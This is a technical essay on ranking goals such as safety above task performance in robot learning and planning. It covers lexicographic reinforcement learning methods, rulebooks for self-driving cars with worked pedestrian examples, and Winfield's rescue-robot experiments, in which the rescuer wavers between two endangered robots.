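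Thresholded Q-learning fails on these tasks with every seed, so succeeding in four training runs out of ten is progress. In a simulator, a designer can train several networks and keep one that works. If each run has a 40% chance of success, five runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. But a network counts as successful here even if it fails in one episode out of ten, and 100 episodes are far too few to check a harm limit of 0.005.

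A third test gives some evidence that the margin matters. The agent had to walk down a branching tree with 32 leaves, each holding a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients, and find the fruit that met a ranked list of requirements. Plain projection and thresholded Q-learning both failed. Cone projection found the right leaf, but only with a suitable Δ, so the designer has to tune this angle instead of a set of weights. The results are averages over just three seeds.

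### Taking turns at training

In LPPG-RL, Qiu and colleagues keep the projection but drop the thresholds and the margin. They look for the direction closest to the lower goal's gradient that doesn't reduce any higher goal to first order.

With several higher goals, projecting onto each in turn can fail, because resolving the second conflict may bring back the first. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm then takes no step, even if a permitted direction exists. LPPG-RL uses Dykstra's algorithm, which cycles through the goals and keeps track of earlier corrections until the direction settles. With three goals, the number a care robot has, each search took 0.9 milliseconds, against 18 for the fastest general-purpose solver in the comparison. With 102 goals, the advantage had disappeared.

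The other change is that the program picks one goal to train at each update, at random with equal probability, and protects only the goals ranked above it. If that leaves no useful direction for the update, it moves up the ranking until it finds one. With three goals, at least a third of the updates, on average, train safety alone.

It needs them, because the projection has no margin. The convergence theorem that Qiu and colleagues prove limits the step size to at most

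2 a·d / (L‖d‖²)

for each protected goal. When two goals conflict, plain projection makes a·d exactly zero, as in the two-parameter example, and the largest step the theorem allows is then zero. Any real step can cost some safety, and the updates devoted to safety have to repair the damage afterwards.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated map with an obstacle between the start and the destination. The agent had to stay on the map, then avoid the obstacle, then reach the destination. These are average scores over ten seeds after a million training steps, where LPPO is the method by Skalse and colleagues that uses multipliers:

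| Method | Staying on the map (at most 100) | Avoiding the obstacle (at most 0) | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random turns | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full LPPG-RL learned to go around the obstacle, which explains its lower score for reaching the destination. Under a strict order, however, the first column decides the ranking, and LPPG-RL comes last. Leaving the map ends an episode early, so an average of 98 means the agent sometimes left it. Qiu and colleagues attribute these exits to the random exploration that remains in training. That is plausible, but preferring LPPG-RL still requires a tolerance of about two points on the top goal.

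With two destinations, the full method scored 587 on the higher-ranked one and 459 on the other. When Qiu and colleagues swapped the ranks, it scored 591 on the new higher-ranked destination and 426 on the other. Without random turns, the agent scored 604 on the lower-ranked destination but only 199 on the higher-ranked one. Cone projection avoided the obstacle in these tests but didn't reach the second destination. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of setting its thresholds without prior knowledge. They had to choose those thresholds themselves, so the comparison partly reflects how hard the older method is to tune.

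Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright first, move forward second and save energy third. It scored 108 for moving forward, compared with 62 for PPO using the benchmark's standard weights, and it used less energy. It did slightly worse on the top goal, scoring 543 instead of 571. At 5 points per step, that means it stayed upright for about 109 steps instead of 114. The gap is small compared with the variation between the five seeds, but Qiu and colleagues attribute it to taking turns between goals, which leaves only part of the training for staying upright. If the top goal were patient safety, a designer would probably want to train on it more often, and would have to decide how often.

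### Conflicts inside an ordinary reward

Most robot training still sums many reward terms, sometimes more than ten. Munn and colleagues keep the sum but stop some of the terms from cancelling each other. Their method, GCR-PPO, estimates a separate value and gradient for each term and sorts the terms into two ranks. Task terms, such as matching a target walking speed, rank above terms that keep the movement smooth and efficient, such as penalties for high motor torque or for pushing joints to their limits.

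When a lower term's gradient conflicts with a higher one's, the program projects the lower gradient to remove the conflict and leaves the higher one unchanged. It projects the gradients of equally ranked terms against each other, so neither term has an advantage. The program then adds up all the gradients and uses the sum to update the network.

Adding the safety gradient to the projected task gradient has an advantage over projection alone, because the safety gradient can more than offset the loss of safety caused by the finite step. In the two-parameter example, with safety as the higher goal, this sum is (−2, 4), and a step of size 0.1 lowers injuries from 2 to 1.80 per thousand trips. The same step size with the ordinary sum of the two gradients, (1, 4), raises them to 2.37. Close to the safest point, the safety gradient is too small to offset the loss.

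Munn and colleagues ranked the task above something like the robot's self-maintenance, which matches the lower two of Asimov's laws. A care robot would need a third rank above both for human safety, but they didn't include that goal or test a third rank.

In 13 simulated tasks with robot arms, hands, walking robots and a drone, the method earned on average 4.6% more total reward than PPO and did better on 10 of the tasks. But nearly nine tenths of the combined improvement came from two tasks, a running humanoid and a two-legged robot that moves its arms while walking. The average gain on the other eleven was about 0.6%. Gains tended to be larger where more terms conflicted. The two-legged robot had about 31 conflicting pairs of terms at a time, while the drone had almost none.

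To see what the ranking contributes, Munn and colleagues also ran the method with all terms at the same rank. On the 13 standard tasks this made no real difference, with an average gain of 4.8%. They then gave two humanoid tasks extra goals, such as a certain stride length or hip height:

| Task with extra goals | Change from PPO with ranks | Change from PPO without ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Running | +79.7% | +30.5% |
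| Throwing a ball | +2.6% | −65.0% |

The ranking seems to matter most when many demands compete. All these figures are for total reward, so they don't show whether a robot did its task better by treating its joints more roughly. Resolving the conflicts lengthened training by up to 54%, which was about 47 minutes in the slowest case.

### Ranking goals with recorded data

The methods described so far learn by trial and error. LexiSafe, by Yang and colleagues, instead trains one network on recorded behaviour, and it protects the higher goal with a multiplier rather than a projection.

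The network learns to imitate the recorded actions, but gives some of them more weight than others. In the first phase, an action's weight is

exp(−A_c),

where A_c is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds what is usual in that state. An action that costs one unit more than usual gets a weight of 0.37, and one that costs a unit less gets 2.7, so the network drifts towards the cheaper actions. In the second phase the weight becomes

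exp(A_r − λA_c),

where A_r is the same comparison for reward and λ is the multiplier. Take an action that brings two extra units of reward and one extra unit of cost. At λ = 3 its weight is 0.37, and at λ = 0 it is 7.4.

If the first phase has brought the estimated cost well below the limit, λ falls to zero and nothing in the second phase keeps the cost that low. LexiSafe therefore behaves more like a threshold than a strict order.

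The cost estimate used to set λ is also less direct than in a simulator, because nobody runs the new policy during training. Yang and colleagues instead estimate its cost from random batches of the recordings. If the recordings show careful staff steering the robot and the new policy is less careful, the estimate can be too low, and λ could then stay at zero while the real harm exceeds the limit.

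### Within the limit is not the lowest cost

Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 simulated tasks, using 250 test runs per task. They scaled costs so that each task's limit is 1. Averaging their results over the 12 tasks for LexiSafe and three of the others gives:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe, which imitates only safe recordings | 0.61 | 0.70 | 9 |
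| FISOR, which uses hard constraints | 0.42 | 0.06 | 12 |
| LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and reward | 0.63 | 0.20 | 12 |
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 | 12 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward and stayed within the limit on every task. Yang and colleagues call this the best result because they treat all costs below 1 as equal. A strict order would put FISOR first and LexiSafe third, because LexiSafe had nearly three times the cost of LSPC-O and nine times that of FISOR. If the costs were injuries to patients, many people would choose FISOR or LSPC-O despite their lower reward.

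A second version of LexiSafe handles several costs in rank order. It lowers the first cost, then lowers each later cost among policies that keep the earlier ones within their limits, and finally raises the reward. A hospital could rank injury to people first, damage to the robot second and deliveries last. If no policy meets the first limit, the later phases have no policies to choose from under this definition, whereas a thresholded order would fall back on the safest policy.

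Yang and colleagues tested this version in a driving simulator with two costs, crashing and speeding. They tried both orders, and each time training lowered the first cost, then the second, and then raised the reward, as intended. A weighted sum didn't produce a satisfactory policy at any of four crash weights between 10 and 5,000. The final policies from the ordered training met both limits, so the test can't show which limit the car would break if it couldn't meet both. The test also didn't include damage to the robot as a cost.

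### What the recordings must contain

The guarantees assume that the recordings cover everything the new policy will do. Yang and colleagues measure coverage by dividing how often the policy takes each action in each state by how often that action and state appear together in the data. This ratio must not exceed a fixed number, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to that number. Suppose the robot will be close to a patient on one step in ten, but the recordings show this on only one step in a thousand. The ratio is then 100, and the robot needs 100 times as much data as it would with perfect coverage.

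This is a problem for safety, because recordings of careful driving contain few close calls to learn from. An action that never appears in the data makes the ratio infinite. Requiring the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour helps keep the ratio low, but it also limits how far the robot can improve on the recorded drivers' safety. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is hard to check in practice. Their proofs also assume that the network can represent the true Q-values exactly.

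Even if all this holds, the theorems don't bound the expected cost of the policy after the second phase, when training has returned to maximizing reward. This is the policy a hospital would deploy. One theorem shows that the expected cost after the first phase exceeds the limit by at most a small error, and another bounds how much reward the policy loses after the second phase.

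## When not every rule can be kept: rulebooks for self-driving cars

The learners described so far settle their priorities during training. A self-driving car can compare possible manoeuvres several times a second while driving and rank them by the rules each would break. It has far more than three goals because traffic law, courtesy and comfort all add rules, and some of these eventually conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to write down such rankings in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, where the production software used about 15 rules. They estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals.

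### Measuring how badly a plan breaks a rule

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible course of events a violation score. A score of 0 means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. If the rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h gives a score of 1 for any speeding, for example, a car that has to break the limit has no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

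With a rulebook, the car takes the least bad option even when every option is terrible, so no situation counts as infeasible. By contrast, a CMDP has no solution if no policy meets its limits.

### Rules without a rank

The designer can rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave them unranked relative to each other. Such an ordering is called a preorder. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x scores worse than y, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules form a single ranked list, this way of comparing plans is the lexicographic order.

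Suppose a parked vehicle partly blocks the lane. The self-driving car can stop behind it, pass closely while staying in the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Getting past ranks above both leaving enough room and staying in the lane, but the rulebook doesn't rank those two against each other. Both ways of passing therefore rank above stopping, and neither ranks above the other.

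Censi and colleagues consider such gaps in the ranking useful. A regulator can fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers, who fill the gaps before the car drives. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing strict preference: ranking two unranked rules, merging two equal rules in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A country could therefore adopt an international rulebook and add local rules at the bottom. The guarantee does not cover adding a rule at the top, so a safety rule added there late could change many earlier decisions.

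If two plans differ only on two rules of equal priority, one plan beats the other only if it is at least as good on both rules and better on one. When each plan is better on a different rule, the designer can compare them by merging the rules into a weighted sum. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead compares the worst score in each group of equal rules. Both methods require the designer to put the scores on a common scale.

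### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake hard, in which case the car behind runs into it. It can swerve across a solid line, or it can continue. These invented numbers describe the options:

| Option | Chance of injuring someone | Damage to the car | Time across the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.01 | $6,000 | 0 s |
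| Cross the line | 0.02 | $0 | 2 s |
| Continue | 0.90 | $1,000 | 0 s |

Braking could injure someone in either car, and crossing the line could injure the pedestrian if she moves the same way. This example scores the chance of each injury, whereas the original rulebooks score definite events. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes.

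If harm to people ranks first, damage to the car second and the solid line third, the car brakes. It accepts $6,000 of damage to reduce the chance of an injury by one in a hundred, and would accept the same damage for a reduction of one in a million.

If the rules against harm and damage have equal rank, neither braking nor crossing the line ranks above the other, since braking causes less harm and crossing causes less damage. Crossing is better than continuing on both counts, so the car avoids driving into the pedestrian. But if an oncoming lorry rules out crossing, only braking and continuing remain, and the rulebook doesn't rank them, because braking causes less harm but running the pedestrian over does less damage to the car.

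Merging the two rules settles this with an exchange rate. If an injury counts as W dollars of damage, the merged scores are:

- Brake: 0.01W + 6,000
- Cross the line: 0.02W
- Continue: 0.90W + 1,000

The car crosses the line if W is below $600,000 and brakes if W is above it. With the lorry in the way, the car continues if W is below about $5,600. Putting harm and damage on the same level therefore brings back the weighted sum, even though the rules still look like a ranking.

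### Less blame and a harder impact

A ranking can also favour a more violent crash. Censi and colleagues tested the planner of a Renault Zoe with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving towards the Zoe at 1 m/s. The Zoe was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could slow by at most 3.5 m/s every second, so it couldn't avoid a collision. If it stayed in its lane, it would still be moving at about 4 m/s on impact.

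The planner first used one rule for all collisions, which scored them by the expected speed at impact. When a vehicle came the wrong way down the car's lane, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to slow down. The researchers then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed but was not at fault.

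This order is defensible, since people driving correctly in their own lane shouldn't suffer for someone else's mistake. But it doesn't put human safety first, if that means minimising injuries. Censi and colleagues present it as an illustration and say the rules in their examples are not the exact specification they use.

### Planning the smallest violation

Minimum-violation planning is the search for the least bad plan. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a trajectory that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no trajectory satisfies all of it. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) considers only trajectories that reach the goal, picks the least unsafe of these, and breaks ties by minimizing a quantity such as travel time. In effect, this ranks the task above safety, because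 the planner can't choose a trajectory that stops short of the goal. Censi and colleagues instead put progress near the bottom of their ranking.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use the method as a fallback. Their system would work as follows:

1. An ordinary planner looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule. If it fails, another program may try to repair its best attempt.
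2. If that fails too, the minimum-violation planner predicts how other road users will move and generates many possible trajectories.
3. It scores each trajectory on each rule, taking into account how far and for how long the car would break it.
4. It picks the trajectory with the best scores in rank order.
5. A safety operator or an automatic check approves the choice. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.
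6. The car drives for a fraction of a second, and the process starts again.

The direct way to do step 4 is to optimise one rule at a time, as the lexicographic policy learners do. With a dozen rules, this takes a dozen optimisations, each with more constraints than the last. A single score that preserves the rules' priority order would need only one optimisation.

### A score that keeps the order

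Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, construct such a score for N ranked rules. Let ρ_i measure how comfortably a plan meets rule i, with a negative value if the plan breaks it. The score is

R = Σ (a^(N−i+1) · m_i + ρ_i / N),

where m_i is 1 if the plan meets rule i and 0 if it doesn't. A plan that meets a more important rule always scores higher, provided that the plans agree on all the rules above it, that a is greater than 2, and that every ρ_i lies between −a/2 and a/2.

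With three rules and a = 2.01, a plan earns 8.12 points for meeting the top rule, 4.04 for the second and 2.01 for the third. The top rule is worth 2.07 points more than the other two together. The average of the ρ values can differ between two plans by at most 2.01, so a plan that breaks the top rule can't outscore one that meets it.

This condition preserves the rules' priority order when plans differ in which rules they meet, but not when they differ only in how badly they break them. Every option in the pedestrian example carries some chance of injury. If the first rule requires zero risk, every option breaks it, and crossing the line ranks first because it is the only option that avoids damage. Braking and continuing break the same two rules, so only the average separates them, and the average depends on how the designer scaled harm against damage. If the first rule allows an injury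 probability of up to 0.015, braking meets it and ranks first.

Veer and colleagues also smooth the jump between breaking and meeting a rule, because their optimiser needs gradients. The guarantee then fails close to the boundary. Suppose one plan barely meets the first rule (ρ₁ = 0.01) and clearly breaks the second, while another barely breaks the first (ρ₁ = −0.01) and clearly meets the second. With the sharpness they use in an illustration, the second plan gets the higher score.

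The planner first checks 7,776 rough trajectories and then refines the best one. In a highway simulator, every planning cycle took less than 0.14 seconds. With the same six rules, the car used the next lane to pass a stationary vehicle, used the hard shoulder when that lane was occupied, and stopped when it was going slowly enough. The tests assumed that the car knew how the other vehicles would move.

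### Levels instead of exact scores

Halder and colleagues divide the score for how badly a plan breaks each rule into levels, then multiply each level by a power of two large enough that all the lower rules together can't outweigh it. This preserves the rules' order of priority as long as every rule has a finite number of levels. On a continuous scale, a single score can't in general represent a strict order of priority.

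For the pedestrian example, suppose harm has levels from 0 to 3, damage has levels from 0 to 3, and the solid line has levels 0 and 1. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

8 × harm + 2 × damage + line.

Harm level 1 covers risk up to a boundary, level 2 covers risk from that boundary up to 0.5, and level 3 covers everything above 0.5. Damage of $1,000 is level 1, and damage of $6,000 is level 3.

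| Option | Score if harm level 1 ends at 0.05 | Score if harm level 1 ends at 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 14 | 14 |
| Cross the line | 9 | 17 |
| Continue | 26 | 26 |

The car crosses the line with the first boundary and brakes with the second. The score keeps the order of the levels in both cases, but the first boundary puts a risk and its double in the same level. Halder and colleagues call this order inversion. They want some differences not to count, such as the one between speeding by 0.5 and 1 km/h. In 10,000 random test problems, finer levels brought the results closer to the strict order. Like thresholds, though, fixed levels change abruptly at their boundaries. With the second boundary, risks of 0.0149 and 0.0151 count as different, while 0.016 and 0.49 count as the same.

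Halder and colleagues use 12 rules in their traffic tests. The top-ranked collision rule has only two levels, so it treats a light touch at walking pace the same as a crash at full speed. If a collision is certain, only lower-ranked rules favor braking first. Censi and colleagues designed their violation scores to avoid this problem. Halder and colleagues mention that violations could be divided into levels differently, and a collision rule with several levels of severity would fit into the same score.

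### Tests on traffic scenes

On 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of test problems for motion planners, planning with the single score took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan, compared with 4.9 seconds for optimising one rule at a time. The slower method found no acceptable trajectory in 51.3% of the scenarios, because its search had to satisfy the constraints from all earlier stages. In the rest, the two methods found almost equally good plans. The planner is meant to replan every 0.2 seconds, so even the faster method was too slow for real-time driving on the computer used. Halder and colleagues haven't yet tested it on a real car.

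In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave up the exact order of priorities to make planning faster. Their planner, developed at the self-driving lorry company TORC Robotics, sorts its rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It squares the violation in each tier and multiplies it by a weight that is much larger for higher tiers.

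Squaring makes the penalty for small violations very small. If safety has a weight of 10,000 and comfort a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.01 gets the same penalty as a comfort violation of 1. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a safety violation, and claim only that the weights favour the higher tiers.

They tested the planner on 150 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It typically took 28 milliseconds to find a plan and at most 104, slightly over the 100 milliseconds between plans. Average compliance across 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points lower than in a replay of the human drive. But compliance was 2.9 points lower for avoiding surfaces the car shouldn't drive on, 2.3 lower for the speed limit and 2.1 lower for staying within the drivable area, mostly in scenes where the planner's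 route differed greatly from the human's. The average also ignores the rules' ranking, so an improvement on a minor rule can cancel a loss on an important one.

The car did 10.1 points worse on two further rules, which measured how closely it followed the recorded route. Hajieghrary and colleagues reasonably argue that this shouldn't count as bad driving, since a different route can be just as safe.

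### Who sets the order?

Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, not engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They consider almost every priority below human safety open to discussion. There seems to be some agreement that human safety belongs at the top. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts gave priority to avoiding harm, even if a car occasionally has to depart from strict traffic law.

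People publicly debating the order of the rules could still overlook the choices made in scoring violations. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 driving rules, gives two ways to score driving too close to other vehicles. One uses the worst moment of the drive and the other adds up all the violations. Many slightly close passes score better than a single very close one under the first method, but can score worse under the second. The same ranking of rules can therefore lead to different choices, depending on the scoring method.

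Supporters of rulebooks can reply that the measures are at least written down, so others can inspect and change them. The planner by Hajieghrary and colleagues also records how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can check this afterwards. This helps only if someone examines the measures as well as the ranking.

### Do people follow a fixed order?

Human drivers may not keep to a single ranking. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the oncoming lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, which most people would approve of. They also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Many drivers might do the same on an empty road, though few regulators would rank passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

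Chang and colleagues checked their rulebook against a public dataset of people's preferences between trajectories and report that it aligns well with human judgement. There can still be exceptions, like the puddle, and their framework lets designers adapt the rulebook to different driving contexts. Refining a shared rulebook, as Censi and colleagues propose, wouldn't be enough here because it can't reverse a priority the rulebook already sets.

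*DriveJudge* (2026) argues that each rule's relevance depends on context. It uses a model that interprets images and text to decide which rules should count in each scene. This could excuse the detour around the puddle, but anyone who wants to know the car's priorities would have to examine the model's decisions as well as the rules.

Written exceptions settle some conflicts between rules without ranking the rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which a car may not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. A car that uses the exception breaks no rule. But someone has to anticipate each exception, and Halder and colleagues think listing every combination of conflicting rules is often impractical.

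A learning agent could instead acquire its priorities from individual cases. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, trains an agent to connect facts about a situation with moral obligations. When the agent acts wrongly, a judge tells it which reason it should have followed, and it learns that reason or a priority between two reasons. In her experiments, the judge is a simple program. Nobody has to write the whole order in advance, but the agent's priorities depend on which cases it has met and who judged them. Priorities between reasons also leave out probabilities, a limitation Dargasz discusses. In the pedestrian example, braking and crossing the line both carry a risk of injury, so the duty not to hurt anyone counts against both. To choose between them, the agent would still need to know that one risk is twice the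 other.

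## Two people in danger at once: the rescue-robot experiments

A rank order can settle a conflict between two rules of different rank, such as avoiding injuries and staying behind a solid line, but it can't determine which of two people to rescue when the same top rule protects both. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) ran into this problem with physical robots that had to keep other robots out of a hole.

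### Simulating each move before making it

The rescuer, A, is a small wheeled robot that has to cross an arena to a goal without entering a hole, a 60 cm square that exists only in software. A second robot, H, stands in for a person. H avoids obstacles but can't detect the hole, and it drives straight towards it. A can stop H only by getting in its way, so that H's obstacle avoidance turns H aside.

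Every half-second, a program on a nearby laptop does the following:

1. It reads the position and heading of each robot from a tracking system.
2. It lists about 30 places near the hole and the goal to which A could drive.
3. It simulates the next ten seconds for each of these moves, assuming that H keeps going straight ahead at the same speed.
4. It scores the predicted danger to each robot and passes the results to A's controller.

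The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second is just enough for 30 simulations of ten seconds each.

The paper explains the scoring through an example with four moves and a human in place of H. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 |
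| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right, and accepts a collision to keep the person out of the hole.

This rule puts the person first, but the example doesn't show that a rank order is necessary. The two columns add up to 10, 20, 8 and 10, so an equally weighted sum selects the same move. The two methods would differ if the rescue wrecked the robot. The rescue would then score 10 for the robot and 4 for the person, a total of 14, and the equally weighted sum would leave the robot standing still while the person fell.

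The robot in the arena used a weighted sum. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), its program added up scores for how close a move brought A to its goal, whether the move endangered A or the others, and how close it brought A to the others. The weights were large enough to put rescue first in this arena, but, like the care robot's weight w, they might not be in another.

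### No one, one and two in danger

| Robots in danger besides A | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not stated | A avoided the hole every time |
| One | Not stated | A rescued H every time |
| Two | 33 | A rescued both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14 |

In the second condition, A started towards its goal, turned aside when the simulation predicted that H would fall, and resumed its route after H had turned away. It is hard to estimate a failure rate from "every time" without knowing the number of runs.

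For the third condition, Winfield and colleagues added another stand-in, H2, and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole. Across all trials, A saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger. If it had gone straight for one of the two in each trial and succeeded as reliably as before, it would have saved at least 33. The sample is small, so the true rate at which A loses both could be from about 27% to 59%.

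In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) says A clearly had time to rescue one of the two robots in danger. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, turning towards the other almost immediately, and losing the time it needed to reach either. In one failed run, A detected both dangers 5.7 seconds after the start and had missed its chance by the 10.5-second mark. Those 4.8 seconds were enough for about ten rounds of simulation.

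The successes depended heavily on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the program sometimes predicted danger for one of them first, and A set off toward it before the program predicted danger for the other.

### Why the robot wavered

On the paper's scale, stopping H gives the two stand-ins scores of 4 and 10, stopping H2 gives 10 and 4, and ignoring both gives 10 and 10. The ranking places both stand-ins above A but does not favour H over H2, so the two rescues are equally good and either is better than ignoring both.

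A tie would do no harm if A broke it once and kept to its choice, but Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that A can change its decision every half-second. The program starts each round from the latest positions and keeps no record of its previous choice. This helps when only one robot is in danger, because the new positions correct earlier errors in the simulation as A gets closer, but when two are in danger, it lets a tiny change in the estimates make A turn towards the other robot.

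Suppose the care robot stands between two patients who are each walking towards an open stairwell. It has six seconds to reach a point 3 m to its left to stop one, or 3 m to its right to stop the other. It moves at 1 m per second and reconsiders every second. Each patient has a 0.90 chance of injury if nobody stops them, but the robot's estimates vary by 0.01, and it goes to whoever seems at greater risk. Turning round takes one second, but its simulation leaves this out.

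| Time | Robot's position | Estimated risk, left and right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Middle | 0.91, 0.90 | Go left |
| 1 s | 1 m to the left | 0.90, 0.91 | Turn round |
| 2 s | 1 m to the left | 0.90, 0.91 | Go right |
| 3 s | Middle | 0.91, 0.90 | Turn round |
| 4 s | Middle | – | Too late for both |

At four seconds the robot has 3 m to go in either direction and only two seconds left. If it had kept going left, it would have arrived at three seconds.

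A robot can waver and still save one of the patients. If the simulation had included turning time, it would have shown at three seconds that the robot could still reach only the right-hand patient, and the robot would have saved her. In general, a robot with exact predictions that always heads for someone it can still save will save at least one person, because each step towards that person keeps the rescue possible. The 2014 program favoured moves towards a robot in danger, whether or not the rescuer would arrive in time. Adding two such attractions can even favour a point between them, as it did for Speedy in Asimov's story.

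### Sticking to a choice

The simplest fix is to make the robot finish one rescue before it considers another. In the example, this saves the left-hand patient, but it also makes the robot ignore new information during a rescue. If that patient stops by herself after one second, a robot that reconsiders can turn round and reach the other patient at exactly six seconds. A committed robot keeps going left and reaches the other patient too late.

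A compromise is to switch only when the other patient's risk is higher by some margin, such as 0.05. The robot then ignores the noise but still reacts when a patient stops walking. Like a robot with slack, it also ignores real differences smaller than the margin, and it will switch back and forth again if the noise is larger than the designer expected.

### Breaking the tie

Winfield and colleagues decided against adding a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering convenience. That is a fair reason to omit it from an experiment, but a robot in a hospital will need some rule, and omitting one doesn't make the outcome neutral.

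The simulated version by Dennis and colleagues shows how a tie-break can be introduced by accident. They rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle and two simulated humans who each had a 50% chance of moving towards it at every step. This program used a true rank order, first keeping the moves with the least total harm to humans, then, among those, the moves with the least harm to the robot, and finally choosing the one that ended nearest the goal. They proved that it would choose a move predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other move would do so too.

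Even so, human 1 never fell and human 2 fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, which was one of the safe squares closest to its goal. From there, the hole lay between the robot and human 2 whenever both humans were in danger. Dennis and colleagues note that choosing at random among the equally close squares would have changed the outcome. If the layout is symmetrical, each human would then have fallen about 36% of the time, which is fairer, but the average number of falls would be the same.

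A reader of Winfield's blog post pointed out a similar solution in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a modern robot that finds two harms exactly equal picks one at random and sticks to it. Sticking to the choice matters more for the care robot than choosing at random, because a new random choice every second would also make it waver. As in lexicographic learning, the designer also has to set how close two options must be to count as tied.

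### Minimising total expected harm

A robot could instead add up the expected injuries to everyone and choose the action with the lowest total. This may stop the wavering without a separate commitment rule, provided the robot accounts for the chance that a rescue fails. After one second in the example, the robot is 2 m from the left-hand point and 4 m from the right-hand one. Suppose its chance of arriving in time is 0.95 for the nearer point and 0.80 for the farther one. Going left then leaves 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.945 expected injuries, and going right leaves 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.9 = 1.08. An error of 0.01 in the patients' risks can't make going right the better choice, and every further step to the left widens the gap.

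The sum treats harm to different people as interchangeable, which a designer may not want. With scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, three collisions total 12, so the robot would let one person fall into the hole to spare three others a bruise. The top-ranked objective therefore still contains a weighted sum of the kind that ranking was meant to replace. The sum also favours whoever is easiest to reach, so a patient in a distant corner could be passed over every time.

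Comparing only the worst outcome of each move avoids adding bruises together, but it would give the robot no reason to rescue anyone when two people are heading for the hole. Someone will fall whatever the robot does, so the worst score is 10 for every move, and the robot could continue towards its goal.

A better plan might save both people, as happened by chance in three runs, but the 2014 program evaluates one move at a time. To plan two moves ahead, with 30 choices for each move, it would have to simulate 900 plans. At ten simulated seconds per plan, this would take 15 seconds, and the robots would be in the hole before it finished.

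### Asimov's order on a humanoid

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, added obedience to the ranking and used two NAO humanoid robots, one as the rescuer and the other again standing in for a person. The arena had two small tables, and in each experiment one marked a dangerous place. About once a second, a separate program layer simulated up to five destinations for the rescuer: the two tables and three points along the other robot's predicted path. The layer could then override the rescuer's current destination.

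| Situation | What the rescuer did |
|---|---|
| It was heading for the dangerous table, with no order | Went to the safe table |
| The "person" ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The "person" walked towards the dangerous table | Blocked the way, then went to its own destination |
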